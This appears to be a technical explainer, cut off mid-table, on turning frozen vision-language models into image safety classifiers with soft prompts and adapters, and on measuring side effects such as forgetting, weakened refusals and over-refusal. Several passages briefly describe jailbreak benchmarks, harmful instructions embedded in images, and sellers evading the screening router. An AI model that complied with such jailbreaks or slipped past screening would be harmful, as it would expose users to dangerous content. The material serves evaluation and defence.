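# Side effects of turning frozen vision-language models into safety classifiers with learned prompts and adapters

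## How a frozen model becomes a safety classifier, and what counts as a side effect

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that takes images and text as input. Developers train VLMs on very large collections of pictures and writing, and the trained models can then be used for many tasks, such as finding a photograph that fits a description, answering questions about a chart, or moderating content. A safety classifier is a model that labels an input or an output as safe or unsafe, or assigns it a category of harm such as violence. A VLM can do this for pictures, text, or both together.

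A developer can build a safety classifier from a base model, meaning a pretrained model with nothing added, instead of training one from scratch. The developer freezes the base model's weights (the billions of numbers set by earlier training) and uses examples labelled safe or unsafe to train a small set of extra parameters to predict the correct safety labels. Side effects arise because nothing in this training limits how the same parameters affect other kinds of input.

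A hypothetical online marketplace for used household goods uses one VLM for two jobs. The VLM answers customers' questions about photographs they send in, such as whether a lamp takes a standard bulb or what the stamp on the back of a plate means. It also screens every picture that sellers upload before it goes on the site. For the screening, the company trains a small added part on 3,000 old uploads labeled by moderators, in which the unsafe images are mostly nudity, gore and firearms. *LoRA-Guard* (Elesedy, Esperanca and colleagues, 2024) describes a text precedent for this shared design, a system for devices such as phones in which a chat model's own language features also feed a content-moderation classifier.

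### Two kinds of model and how each yields a label

A matching model scores how well a picture and a piece of text fit together. The best-known example is CLIP, the subject of *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). It has two parts: an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder, which turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. CLIP's developers trained the two encoders jointly on some 400 million image-text pairs, with the task of working out which picture in a batch belonged with which text. The model writes nothing. Its output is a similarity score, the cosine of the angle between the image vector $v$ and the text vector $t$:

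$$s(v,t) = \frac{v \cdot t}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}$$

To turn this into a safety classifier, the developer supplies one text vector for "safe" and another for "unsafe", computes both similarities and passes them through a softmax, a function that converts scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{s_U/\tau}}{e^{s_U/\tau} + e^{s_S/\tau}}$$

Here $s_U$ and $s_S$ are the similarities to the two text vectors, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the gap between them affects the probabilities. Suppose an upload scores 0.27 against "unsafe" and 0.24 against "safe", with a temperature of 0.01. Dividing the gap of 0.03 by the temperature gives 3, and the probability of "unsafe" is about 95%. An upload that scores 0.12 and 0.09 also gets 95%, although it resembles neither description much. Because the probabilities depend only on the gap, a two-label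 softmax can't show that a picture fits neither label, which matters a good deal for unfamiliar pictures.

The two text vectors can come from sentences the developer writes or from training. In *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022) trained the Q16 classifier by learning one vector per label, without changing CLIP's encoders.

A generative vision-language model takes an image and some text and writes an answer. Its core is a language model that represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector, so the image must be converted into the same form. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presented LLaVA, in which CLIP's image encoder produces a grid of feature vectors and a trained matrix maps each one into the language model's space for words. The language model then writes its answer one token at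 a time, and each token's probability depends on the image, the instruction and the tokens already written.

Current models keep that design and refine its parts. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of models, including one with 8 billion parameters, that have a vision encoder, a language model and a small network between them. This network compresses each two-by-two block of image features into a single visual token. Qwen3-VL also adds image features from intermediate layers of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in the earlier Qwen 2.5 VL, the image vectors sit in the language model's context like the embedding of any other token. Anything else a developer places in that context therefore shares it with the image and the question.

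One of the two common ways to get a safety label from a generative model is to read the probabilities of its first output token. The developer writes an instruction that asks for a one-word verdict and looks at the model's raw scores, called logits, for the two permitted labels. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, calculate the unsafe score by applying a softmax to those two logits and ignoring all other tokens. If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 6%, "safe" 2% and everything else 92%, the score is 6/(6+2), or 75%. If the score is above a threshold, the system blocks the upload or sends it to a moderator. Weng and colleagues stress that the wording of the instruction is part of the classifier, even though rewriting it changes no weights.

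The other way is to have the model write its verdict as text and then parse it. *IndicGuard* (2026), a safety classifier for conversations in Indian languages, takes a prompt that lists 23 harm categories and writes a short structured record: whether the user's message is safe, whether the reply is safe, and which categories apply. A written verdict gives more detail than a single score, but it gives no probability unless the developer also reads the token scores.

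### What the developer adds

The lightest way to steer a frozen generative model is with a soft prompt, which is a few continuous vectors placed in the model's input like extra tokens. Gradient descent sets their values by adjusting them in small steps to reduce error, so they need not correspond to any word. A prompt of $k$ vectors has $k \times d$ parameters, where $d$ is the length of each of the model's vectors. In a matching model, the learned vectors can go into the text encoder's input in the same way.

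A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter acts inside the model. The developer adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to a frozen weight matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. According to the survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026), this reduces the number of trainable parameters from $mn$ to $(m+n)r$, where the rank $r$ is a small number the developer chooses. The developer also chooses which matrices get an adapter. The original LoRA adapted two matrices in each attention module, the part of a layer through which tokens exchange information. *IndicGuard* uses rank-16 adapters in both the attention and feed-forward modules of its language model and keeps the vision layers frozen.

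The bottleneck adapter is an older design, a small network inserted between existing layers. It reduces each token's vector to a narrow width $b$, applies a simple nonlinear function, expands the result back to the full width $d$ and adds it to the original vector. Including bias terms, it has $2db + b + d$ parameters. *Gamma-Guard* (2025) adds similar small residual adapters to existing text-only safety classifiers. Each adapter's gate starts at zero, so the adapters don't change the classifier's behavior before training.

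Finally, a separate classification head is a small classifier that takes the model's internal vectors as input. For two labels, logistic regression is enough. It multiplies the internal vector $h$ by a weight vector $w$, adds an offset $b$, and converts the result into a probability with the sigmoid function $\sigma$, giving $\hat{y} = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$. *The Safety Reminder* (2025) uses a head of this form on a VLM's final layer, at the position of the last soft-prompt vector, and trains the head and soft prompt together.

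The sizes differ by four orders of magnitude. The counts below are calculated for a hypothetical language model with about 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and vectors 4,096 numbers wide. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) lists the same layer count and vector width for Qwen3.5-9B, a slightly larger model. The hypothetical model also has square attention matrices and feed-forward modules three times as wide as the vectors. Counts for a real model will differ somewhat.

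| Added part | Setting | Trainable parameters | Share of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification head | two labels | 4,097 | 0.00005% |
| Soft prompt | 20 vectors | 81,920 | 0.001% |
| LoRA adapter | rank 16, two attention matrices per layer | 8.4 million | 0.10% |
| Bottleneck adapter | width 64, one per layer | 16.9 million | 0.21% |
| LoRA adapter | rank 16, all attention and feed-forward matrices | 41.9 million | 0.52% |

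A small number of learned parameters can have a large effect. Every later token can attend to a soft prompt's 20 vectors at every layer, so those 82,000 numbers can change the whole computation. The parameter count is mostly useful for estimating training and storage requirements.

Much of the appeal of freezing the model is that training needs less memory and less labelled data. Li and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that full fine-tuning, which trains every weight, takes 16 gigabytes of GPU memory per billion parameters. An 8-billion-parameter model would then need about 128 gigabytes, while an individual can fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA on one 24-gigabyte consumer card. Labelled data are scarce because moderators' time is expensive and some unsafe material is rare or illegal to keep. A set of 3,000 examples is small for adjusting 8 billion weights, but it is more useful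 when the base model already represents most of what the pictures show and training only has to separate two labels.

Another reason to adapt the existing model is to avoid running a second one. The marketplace could instead run a dedicated safety model next to the one that talks to customers. One candidate is Meta's Llama Guard 4, which *ReasoningShield* (2025) describes as a 12-billion-parameter classifier for text and images. It would bring the total from 8 billion parameters to 20 billion, while a LoRA adapter for the existing model would add under 1%. But sharing the model also means that the added part can change what customers read when they ask about a lamp, which a separate safety model could do only by blocking something.

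### Side effects and out-of-task inputs

Here, a side effect is an unintended difference between the adapted model and the base model on out-of-task inputs, which are inputs outside what the classifier was trained for.

This definition measures side effects against the base model's output, whether or not that output is correct. If the base model misreads the stamp on a plate and the adapted model misreads it in the same way, the error is not a side effect. If the adapted model now reads the stamp correctly, the change is a side effect, though a welcome one. The definition also excludes a wrong label on an upload much like the training examples, because that is an ordinary classification error that ordinary accuracy tests will find.

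A comparison on a labelling task has to use the same written instruction for the base model and the adapted one. Otherwise, the difference between their results will reflect the change in wording as well as the learned prompt or adapter.

A soft prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged but can still have side effects, because it changes the model's outputs while it is attached. Attached means active while the model processes a given input. *SPADE* (2026), a method that trains soft prompts to detect machine-written text, can mislead on this point because it says that LoRA modifies the model's internal behaviour, whereas a soft prompt keeps the pretrained model untouched. A classification head does leave the model's written answers unchanged when it is the only trained part, because it reads the model's internal vectors and passes nothing back to the model.

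Three kinds of out-of-task input call for separate treatment, since a model can pass a test on one and fail on another.

Some side effects appear when the classifier screens content unlike its training data. In the marketplace, this might be a photographed note with a handwritten threat, a helmet with a Nazi emblem, or an X-ray that a seller uploaded by mistake. The moderators' 3,000 training examples contained nothing like these. The company hopes that training will carry over to such content, so correcting a wrong label is an intended effect. The side effects are right labels that become wrong and confidence that rises with no gain in accuracy. Somebody has to label the unfamiliar pictures too, to tell the intended changes from the side effects.

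Some requests don't call for a safety verdict. For example, a customer might ask how many screws hold a bracket in place, or want the washing instructions on a label transcribed. The adapted model might answer worse or more tersely than the base model did, or it might reply "safe" to the question about screws because training rewarded one-word verdicts. A drop in performance on tasks the base model could do is called forgetting. It can also affect matching models, for instance when the company also uses CLIP to search its catalogue.

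Developers train most generative VLMs to decline certain requests before anyone builds a classifier on them. Test requests can show whether turning a model into a classifier changes this behaviour. If a customer sends a photograph of two cleaning products and asks how to make a poisonous gas from them, the base model declines, but the adapted model might comply. The adapted model might also refuse to say whether it is safe to store the two bottles in one cupboard. Refusing a harmless request, or flagging it as unsafe, is over-refusal. Matching models do not refuse requests, because they do not write answers.

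Labelling a harmful request and refusing it are different tasks, though they are easy to confuse because both concern harm. A classifier only needs to label the poisonous-gas request "unsafe", while a chat model should decline it. The same weights now have to do both, but the labelled examples trained them only to label.

The kind of input depends on the request as much as on the picture. If a seller uploads a photograph of a kitchen knife, it counts as unfamiliar content, because the model has to decide whether the knife belongs with the firearms in its training data. If a customer asks how to sharpen the knife, the photograph is part of a different task. If someone asks how to hurt a person with it, the request tests whether the model refuses. The image vectors are identical in all three cases, so a system that used only the picture could not distinguish them.

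## Deciding when the added part is active

An attached soft prompt or adapter takes part in the computation for every input, even though the base model's weights stay frozen. The company decides, in how it builds the system, whether a prompt trained to screen the marketplace's uploads is also active when a customer asks about a lamp. If the prompt is detached, the customer gets exactly the answer the base model would give.

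### How an attached part changes the calculation

A soft prompt works through attention. In one attention head, the current token has a query vector $q$, and each token $i$ that it can attend to has a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. The head weights each token by the match between query and key, and its output $h$ is the weighted average of the values:

$$h = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i e^{q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_h}}\,v_i, \qquad Z=\sum_i e^{q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_h}}$$

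Here $d_h$ is the length of the key vectors. Now add prompt tokens with keys $k'_j$ and values $v'_j$, and hold all the original queries, keys and values fixed. Let $Z'$ be the sum of the exponentials for the prompt tokens alone, and let $v$ be the weighted average of their values, calculated in the same way as $h$. The head now divides by $Z+Z'$, so its output becomes:

$$h' = \frac{Zh + Z'v}{Z+Z'} = (1-\lambda)\,h + \lambda v, \qquad \lambda = \frac{Z'}{Z+Z'}$$

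The number $\lambda$ is the share of attention that goes to the prompt, and $v$ is what the prompt contributes. Exponentials are positive, so $\lambda$ is above zero for every token that can attend to the prompt. The head's output therefore changes on every input, unless $v$ equals $h$.

The change can be tiny or large. Suppose 500 image and text tokens each have a match score of 0, so each adds 1 to $Z$. Two prompt tokens that also score 0 receive 0.4% of the attention. If training raises their scores to 5, each adds about 148, and together they receive 37%. The share depends on the query, so the same prompt could receive 37% on an upload and almost nothing on a question about a lamp. But training on safety labels alone includes no loss term to keep the share low on the question about the lamp.

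The formula also implies that a soft prompt can't change the original tokens' attention weights relative to each other within this one head, because it shrinks them all by the same factor. This limit doesn't apply to the whole model, because the head's changed output feeds into the next layer and gives the original tokens different queries, keys and values there. These differences can build up from layer to layer.

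A LoRA adapter changes the matrices themselves. With a frozen matrix $W$, thin trained matrices $B$ and $A$, and a scaling factor $s$, the model computes with

$$W' = W + sBA$$

and an input vector $x$ gives $Wx + sB(Ax)$ where it used to give $Wx$. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, used this form to train text-only safety classifiers. They set $B$ to zero at the start, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the base model. Their scaling factor was 16 at rank 16, where the original LoRA rule would have given 4 for the same settings, so rank alone doesn't fix the strength of an adapter.

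After training, the adapter has no effect on a vector $x$ only if $BAx$ is zero. At rank 16, $A$ reduces a vector of 4,096 numbers to 16. Many vectors would give 16 zeros, but a real token's vector almost never will. An attached adapter therefore also changes nearly every input, by an amount that varies with the input.

A developer can remove the learned prompt by leaving its vectors out of the input, and the adapter by skipping the term $sBA$. The model then computes what it computed before they were added. The exception is a merged adapter, where the developer has added $sBA$ to $W$ and stored only the sum to save computation. Subtracting $sBA$ may not restore $W$ exactly, because the 16-bit number formats common for model weights keep only a few significant digits. Keeping a copy of the original weights avoids this problem.

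### A study that found no forgetting with prompts

In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple compared soft prompts with LoRA adapters on Qwen3-VL-8B and concluded that the prompts cause no forgetting. They tested object detection and used no safety labels, but their reasoning would apply to any prompt trained for one task, so a developer of a safety classifier could easily use it too.

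The model had to draw boxes around objects of named classes in 20 specialised collections, such as aerial photographs, industrial parts and medical scans, after training on ten annotated images. The researchers scored the boxes by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the labels are correct and the boxes fit the objects closely.

The first experiment compared all six orders of image, prompt and text on nine of the collections. The best order was image, prompt, text, which averaged 12.4 mAP, against 8.9 for the model with no prompt. Putting the prompt first, the usual choice for text-only models, gave 9.6. Three of the orders averaged less than the model with no prompt. The paper's abstract gives 10.0 for the best order and 8.4 for putting the prompt first, while the detailed results give 12.4 and 9.6, so the size of the advantage is less certain than its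 direction.

The researchers explain the result by what each token can attend to. In the language model, each token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens. A prompt placed between the image and the question can therefore attend to every image token, and every word of the question can attend to the prompt. A prompt at the front has no earlier tokens to attend to. Image tokens that come before the prompt also have a $\lambda$ of zero, so the model represents the picture exactly as the base model would.

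Each prompt vector started as the embedding of a single space character, which beat four other starting points on average. This starts training close to the base model's behaviour. The researchers describe the match as exact, but an extra space still takes some attention. An adapter with $B$ at zero does match the base model exactly at the start.

With these choices, prompts of one to three vectors averaged 14.2 mAP over the 20 collections, up from 10.8 for the model with no prompt. A LoRA adapter of rank 64, the best of six ranks tested, also averaged 14.2. The prompts had 7,168 parameters on average, and the adapter had 174.6 million. Results differed widely by subject. The adapter scored 20.2 on aerial images, compared with 9.0 for the prompt, but the prompt scored 13.8 on sports images, compared with 9.6 for the adapter. Most of these figures come from single training runs, and the researchers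 claim only that the prompts match the adapter.

They then measured how the adapters affected other skills, using NaturalBench, a set of questions about pictures. Its group accuracy gives credit only when a model answers every question in a related group correctly. The base model scored 37.1. The score fell further as rank increased, by 35% to about 24 at rank 64 and by 56% to about 16 at rank 128. Rank 64 also had the best detection score, so an evaluation of object detection alone would have missed this loss.

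The result was very different on a second test, RefCOCO, which asks a model to find the object that a phrase describes. A rank-4 adapter trained on one collection lowered the average across RefCOCO's eight test sets by only 0.01 points. The researchers infer that the risk of forgetting grows with rank. The NaturalBench results support this, but the RefCOCO result adds little because the researchers tested only rank 4 there, and a rank-64 adapter might also have left this skill intact.

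It is hard to judge whether the 35% applies to other adapters. Forgetting can depend on how long and how intensively a developer trains, and the paper describes its LoRA training in two incompatible ways, once as 30 epochs with an effective batch size of 32 and once as 70 steps with a batch size of 2. The figure is therefore more useful as a warning about high ranks than as an estimate for a safety adapter.

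### A detached prompt against an attached adapter

For the prompts, the researchers report a loss of exactly zero on both tests. They did not need to run anything to get this result, because the prompt is "simply not supplied off-domain". When the model answers a NaturalBench question, it has no prompt in its input, so it is the same as the base model.

The adapter, by contrast, stayed attached during the same questions. So the comparison changes two things at once, the kind of added part and whether it is active:

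| Added part | Attached during ordinary questions | Detached during ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt | not measured | no loss, by construction |
| LoRA adapter, rank 64 | 35% relative loss on NaturalBench | no loss, by construction, if not merged |

The two parts can be compared fairly only within the same column. They tie in the right-hand column, but nobody knows which is worse in the left-hand column because the researchers didn't ask NaturalBench questions with a detection prompt attached.

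They argue that an adapter would need a separate copy of the model for each domain, or a continual learning method, to offer the same guarantee. That is true of merged adapters, but an unmerged adapter leaves the base weights unchanged, so it can be skipped for any request that doesn't need it.

Prompts are easier to switch on and off than adapters. The researchers stored each prompt as a few new rows in the model's table of token embeddings, and a request activates it by including the matching placeholder tokens. An unmodified standard serving program can therefore handle both prompted and unprompted requests. Switching an adapter means adding or skipping an extra calculation in every layer that has one. Prompts also take up less storage, averaging about 30 kilobytes, compared with 666 megabytes for the rank-64 adapter. These differences matter for a company with dozens of classifiers, but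 they don't affect what either part does to an answer while it is attached.

In the same study, an attached prompt sometimes did serious damage. On one collection of plant and animal pictures, the model scored 27.6 mAP with no prompt and 5.9 with a prompt of eight vectors, so 33,000 trained numbers at the input can wipe out most of an ability the frozen model had. A two-vector prompt scored 28.8 in the main results, but 13.7 and 19.6 when the researchers repeated the training with two other random seeds. The average of the three runs, 20.7, is also below the score with no prompt. These losses are on the task the prompts were trained for, so they don't count as side effects in the sense used here.

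The researchers saw something similar with a robot. They adapted π0.5, a model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements, to three simulated kitchen tasks with ten demonstrations each. On two tasks, prompts raised the base model's success rate from 5% to 23.3% and 31.7%. On the third, opening a drawer, the same kind of prompt lowered it from 30.0% to 21.7%, while LoRA adapters raised it to between 66.7% and 78.3%. The researchers think the prompt overrode a competent policy, because it alters the input in the same way on every trial, including those the model would have handled well without it.

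Each result comes from 60 trials, so the drop on the drawer task is from 18 successes to 13, which is weak evidence on its own. Stopping training early, at 750 of 2,000 steps, gave 45.0%, which fits the idea that the fully trained prompt was too strong.

None of this establishes that an attached safety prompt would harm answers about lamps, only that frozen weights don't rule it out.

### Ways to arrange a shared model

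A company that wants labels and ordinary answers from the same base model has four main arrangements to choose from.

| Layout | Effect on ordinary answers | Extra cost of a label | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy | none | a full run of a second model, which also takes up memory | wrongly blocked content |
| Switched adapter | none when correctly routed | a full run with the adapter attached | routing errors |
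| Separate path or head | none if only the path is trained | very small if the path reuses the base model's calculation | weaker labels if the path is too simple |
| Always-on prompt | possible on every request | a few more tokens | any answer can change |

A separate copy gives the developer the most freedom in training, because customers never read its output. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardReasoner-Omni*, trained separate safety classifiers of 3 and 7 billion parameters that handle text, images, video and audio. Any loss of general skill matters only if someone later sends the classifier general requests, which could happen if a company retires one of its two models to save money. *Towards Policy Adaptive Image Guardrail Benchmark and Method* (2026) reports that existing vision-language safety classifiers overfit to the written policy they trained on and lose basic instruction-following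 ability and general knowledge. Because of such losses, the marketplace would be unwise to let its screening copy answer customers.

With a switched adapter, the two jobs share one set of frozen weights, and the serving program attaches the adapter only for screening. A frozen model can use several adapters this way. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a text classifier with two rank-16 adapters on a frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one for the guard and one for reconstructing the reasoning on demand.

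The drawback is that the system has to run the whole model twice when one input needs both a label and an answer, for instance a photograph in a customer's chat that the company wants to screen before replying. Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* that LoRA changes all the model's intermediate vectors. The system therefore can't reuse the calculation behind the answer to produce the label, so the adapter saves memory but not the time of a second run.

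A model with separate paths for generation and classification doesn't need to switch the added parameters on and off. It generates answers with the base weights alone and uses the added parameters only to produce the safety label. Elesedy and colleagues designed LoRA-Guard this way so that its low-rank adapters cannot degrade the generated text. They report that it needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer additional parameters than existing approaches. LoRA-Guard works on text, but the same reasoning applies to models that also take images.

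Krishna and colleagues built paths that also save time. The paths run beside a text model and read its internal vectors without changing them. They add less than 1% to the computation, while a separate classifier of the same size as the base model adds 100%. Krishna and colleagues compared three designs: logistic regression on the base model's vectors, a stack of small bottleneck layers, and a shrunken side network that reads the vectors at every layer. They scored each by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random unsafe example above a random safe one.

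Logistic regression was sometimes enough. With Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 0.90 at detecting unsafe user requests, the same as the separate 7-billion-parameter classifier. On the harder task of detecting false claims in summaries, with Mistral-7B as the base, it scored 0.62, while the side network reached 0.90 and the separate classifier 0.92. A developer who wants labels without affecting the model's answers can therefore start with logistic regression and switch to a larger added part, such as the side network, if the labels are poor.

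*HoliSafe* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to vision-language models with its Visual Guard Module. The module combines the image tokens' vectors from the language model's last layer into one vector, by averaging or another pooling method, and a small two-layer network labels that vector with a harm category or "safe". In one example, the module labels a picture of a theft "property crimes" with a probability of 91.9%.

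Along with this head, Lee and colleagues trained the vision encoder, the connection between vision and language, and LoRA adapters in the language model, because they wanted the model to refuse harmful requests as well as label pictures. The supplement to the later conference version, *HoliSafe* (2026), lists LoRA ranks of 64 and 128. Although the module is a plug-in component, the released models are adapted throughout, so their answers to ordinary questions can differ from the base model's. Someone choosing a classifier needs to check which parameters the developers trained, because the name of the added component doesn't show this.

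These models did poorly as classifiers in an outside test. Zhu and colleagues measured average F1 scores, which reflect both missed cases and false alarms, of 57% for the 7-billion-parameter version built on Qwen2.5-VL and 92% for their own separate classifier of the same size. The layout may explain little of that gap, since Zhu and colleagues trained on 181,000 examples and Lee and colleagues on about 10,000 safety examples. The module also labels the picture, while some of the benchmarks require judging a picture and a text together. For example, the module isn't designed to catch a request for poisonous gas paired with a harmless photograph of two cleaning products.

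An always-on prompt is the easiest to build, since the company adds the same vectors to every request and needs no router. It makes sense when the prompt is meant to change the model's answers, as with safety prompts that get a chat model to refuse harmful requests. If the prompt only has to produce labels, leaving it on risks side effects on every customer question with no benefit.

### Prompts and adapters in a running conversation

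Detaching a part between two turns of a conversation is harder than detaching it between two unrelated requests. Suppose a customer sends a photograph, the company attaches the soft prompt to screen it, and the customer then asks about the lamp in the same conversation. If the prompt vectors are still in the context, every token of the new question can attend to them, and the formula for $\lambda$ applies again. The soft prompt is then still active, even though the company meant to use it only for screening the photograph.

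Deleting the vectors isn't quite enough either, because serving programs save time by storing the keys and values of earlier tokens and reusing them in later turns. The model computed the entries for tokens after the prompt with the prompt attached, so they still carry its influence. Similarly, if the model read the photograph with a LoRA adapter attached, the stored keys and values differ from the base model's, and switching the adapter off for the next turn doesn't correct them. The written verdict also stays in the conversation, where the word "unsafe" may well affect later replies.

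The safe procedure is to do the screening in a separate branch. The system copies the conversation, adds the learned prompt and reads the label, then discards the branch and answers from the original. If the prompt comes after the picture and the rest of the conversation, the branch can reuse all the stored keys and values, because the prompt does not affect the tokens before it. Krishna and colleagues reused stored computation in the same way for an ordinary written instruction, which they appended after the user's request or the model's reply. A prompt at the front of the input or a LoRA adapter would force the system to process everything again.

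### The cost of routing errors

For the marketplace, the router can be a simple rule that applies the classifier to pictures from the upload form and not to messages from the chat window. The rule depends on where an input comes from, not on its content, so a kitchen knife for sale can't be confused with a question about sharpening one, and only a programming mistake can make the rule fail.

When different kinds of request arrive through the same channel, a system needs a router that classifies them by content. Krishna and colleagues tested one in text models. A small classifier checked each input, and the system switched on a second part to make the reply safer only if the input was classified as unsafe. This improved the score on StrongREJECT, a test with harmful requests, by 93% and kept 98% of the performance on MTBench, a test of general conversation. The routing problem is the same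 here, although their added part changed replies instead of producing labels.

The average cost of routing errors is easy to work out. Say the base model answers 80% of customers' questions correctly with the prompt detached and 50% with it attached, and the router wrongly attaches it for 2% of them. The resulting accuracy is

$$0.98 \times 80\% + 0.02 \times 50\% = 79.4\%$$

so the errors cost 0.6 points. In general the cost is the error rate multiplied by the gap between the two accuracies. An always-on prompt amounts to an error rate of 100%, and would cost the full 30 points. A fairly ordinary router therefore removes most of the harm that even a very damaging prompt could do, and the "zero forgetting" result for soft prompts is the special case of a router that makes no mistakes.

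The errors probably won't fall evenly across requests, although the average was calculated as if they did. A router that looks for dangerous content will tend to misroute harmless questions about knives, medicines and cleaning products. If such questions make up 5% of the traffic and account for all of the errors, the router misroutes 40% of them. Accuracy on those questions falls from 80% to 68%, while overall accuracy is still 79.4%. A company that looked only at overall accuracy would not notice the drop.

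The router can also make the opposite error and leave the prompt off when an upload needs screening. The effect is again the error rate multiplied by how much the prompt changes the labels. But some people try to cause this error. A seller who finds a caption or image style that makes the router skip the classifier can use it on every upload. An error rate of 2% measured on ordinary uploads doesn't show how often the router fails on that seller's uploads.

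When the router's confidence is low, the system can process the request twice, once with the added part attached to get the label and once without it to get the answer. The label still benefits from the training, and the answer keeps the base model's wording. This requires one extra run for each such request.

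## Building the test set and measuring the change

To find side effects, the developer gives the same inputs to the base model and the adapted model and compares their answers to each input. The learned prompt or adapter stays attached for every input, including the questions about lamps, because without it the adapted model is identical to the base model. A separate run through the company's router then shows how much of the change would reach customers.

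The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect the test inputs and sort them into groups before looking at any answers. Leave out everything that went into training the added part or choosing its settings.
2. Write one instruction for each group and give it to both models. Pictures to label come with the screening instruction, and questions go in as a customer would write them.
3. Fix the decoding, the rule for choosing each token. At temperature zero, the usual choice, the model always takes the most probable token. Keep the image resolution, length limit, software and hardware the same.
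4. Run the base model twice and the adapted model once.
5. Save the written answer to each input, the probabilities behind it and whether it was correct.
6. Match the records for each input and calculate the measures separately for each group.

The second base run shows how often answers change even without the learned prompt or adapter. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) reran a text model at temperature zero and also tried other hardware and serving software. These changes should have made no difference, but correctness changed on 1.3% to 2.8% of the questions. The wording of the instruction and the random seed used in training also add variation.

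The inputs can also come in matched pairs. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) wrote 15,401 harmful requests in two forms, one asking for an answer in words and the other for a point or box on the picture, with the same picture and intent in both. Averaged over five VLMs, the refusal rate was 31 to 59 percentage points lower when the request asked for a point or box, depending on the type of harm. A test set that asked only for answers in words would have missed this, so the harmful requests should cover every form of output that users can request from the company's system.

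### Seven groups of inputs

| Group | Example from the marketplace | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | an X-ray uploaded by mistake | false alarms on unfamiliar but harmless content |
| Harmless images that resemble harmful ones | a toy gun, a mannequin's arm | labels that depend on surface features |
| Harm types absent from training | a handwritten threat | harm that the base model caught and the adapted model misses |
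| Visual question answering | how many screws hold a bracket | forgetting, and verdicts in place of answers |
| Reading text in images | washing instructions on a label | loss of fine visual detail |
| Text-only chat | a question about returning goods | changes that need no picture |
| Harmful requests | how to make a gas from two cleaning products | weakened refusals |

For ordinary images, a developer can use the module of everyday harmless queries in *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for safety classifiers. The module includes pictures and questions from MME, a general test of multimodal models. The full benchmark has about 184,000 samples from 37 sources, but only 22% are harmless, and more than half are jailbreaks, which are requests written to get around a model's safety training. An average score across all samples would therefore be a poor measure of how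 a classifier handles ordinary uploads.

Another section of the test set replaces each input with a blank one, such as an empty picture of the same size. When the classifier screens uploads, the only other input is the company's fixed instruction, so a blank picture contains nothing to flag. If the adapted model labels it unsafe and the base model doesn't, the learned prompt or adapter has shifted the verdict regardless of the picture. This test takes almost no effort and should be among the first a developer runs.

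Ready-made harmless lookalikes are harder to find. *Omni-UBench* pairs harmless pictures with phrases common in jailbreaks to test whether the classifier reacts to the phrase alone. In *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) wrote harmful instructions into pictures and asked models only to describe the image. Each picture has a counterpart with a harmless instruction. Qwen-2.5-VL-7B refused 0.5% of the harmless versions and 20.9% of the harmful ones, while GPT-4.1 refused 0.6% and 70.4%, respectively.

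Only the harmless half measures over-refusal cleanly. The best response to the harmful half is to describe the picture and warn about the text without repeating it, and the benchmark's human baseline scores 100% both for this behaviour and for refusal. An adapted model that refuses more of these pictures may have become more careful or just less useful. Both benchmarks also put the alarming content in text, and neither has toy guns. MOSSBench is closer to what the marketplace needs, but as Ren and colleagues point out, it has only 300 harmless requests. The company would probably have to photograph some toy guns itself.

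The developer can test how the classifier handles new harm types by leaving whole categories out of training. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) suits this because it sorts unsafe items into 15 harm categories and reserves 5,000 items for testing. Its labels have five levels of safety, so the developer must choose which levels count as unsafe before using them with a two-label classifier. *ProGuard* (2025) uses a more demanding test of whether a classifier can detect that a risk fits none of its existing categories. In all these tests, the harm types are absent only from the training of the added part. The base model's training data may well have included thousands of threatening notes, and the comparison shows whether the adapted model can still use what the base model learned from them.

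VQAv2 is a common choice for testing how well a model answers questions about pictures, and OCRBench for testing how well it reads text in them. If customers can ask the model to point at things, the test set can also include PointArena, which checks whether a predicted point falls on the right object. Shayegani and colleagues used PointArena and measured pointing ability separately from refusal, because a model that fails to mark a dangerous object may be bad at finding it rather than refusing.

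For text-only chat, Kübler and colleagues ran six benchmarks with a total of 25,282 questions, mostly exam questions. They include IFEval for following instructions and MMLU-Pro for academic knowledge. MT-Bench has only 80 items, but it is more like a conversation because each item has two turns. Text-only benchmarks are particularly useful for testing a soft prompt that always followed a picture in training, because they put it in a context that training never covered.

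VLSBench and VLSU supply harmful requests for VLMs. Shayegani and colleagues chose VLSU items in which the picture is harmless and only its combination with the question is harmful. They also kept 300 benign VLSU items as controls. Without benign items, a model that refuses every request would look perfectly safe.

### Counting changed answers

Suppose the developer asks both models 1,000 questions about pictures. The base model gets 700 right and the adapted model 690. Matching the answers question by question gives this table:

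| | Adapted model right | Adapted model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model right | 640 | 60 | 700 |
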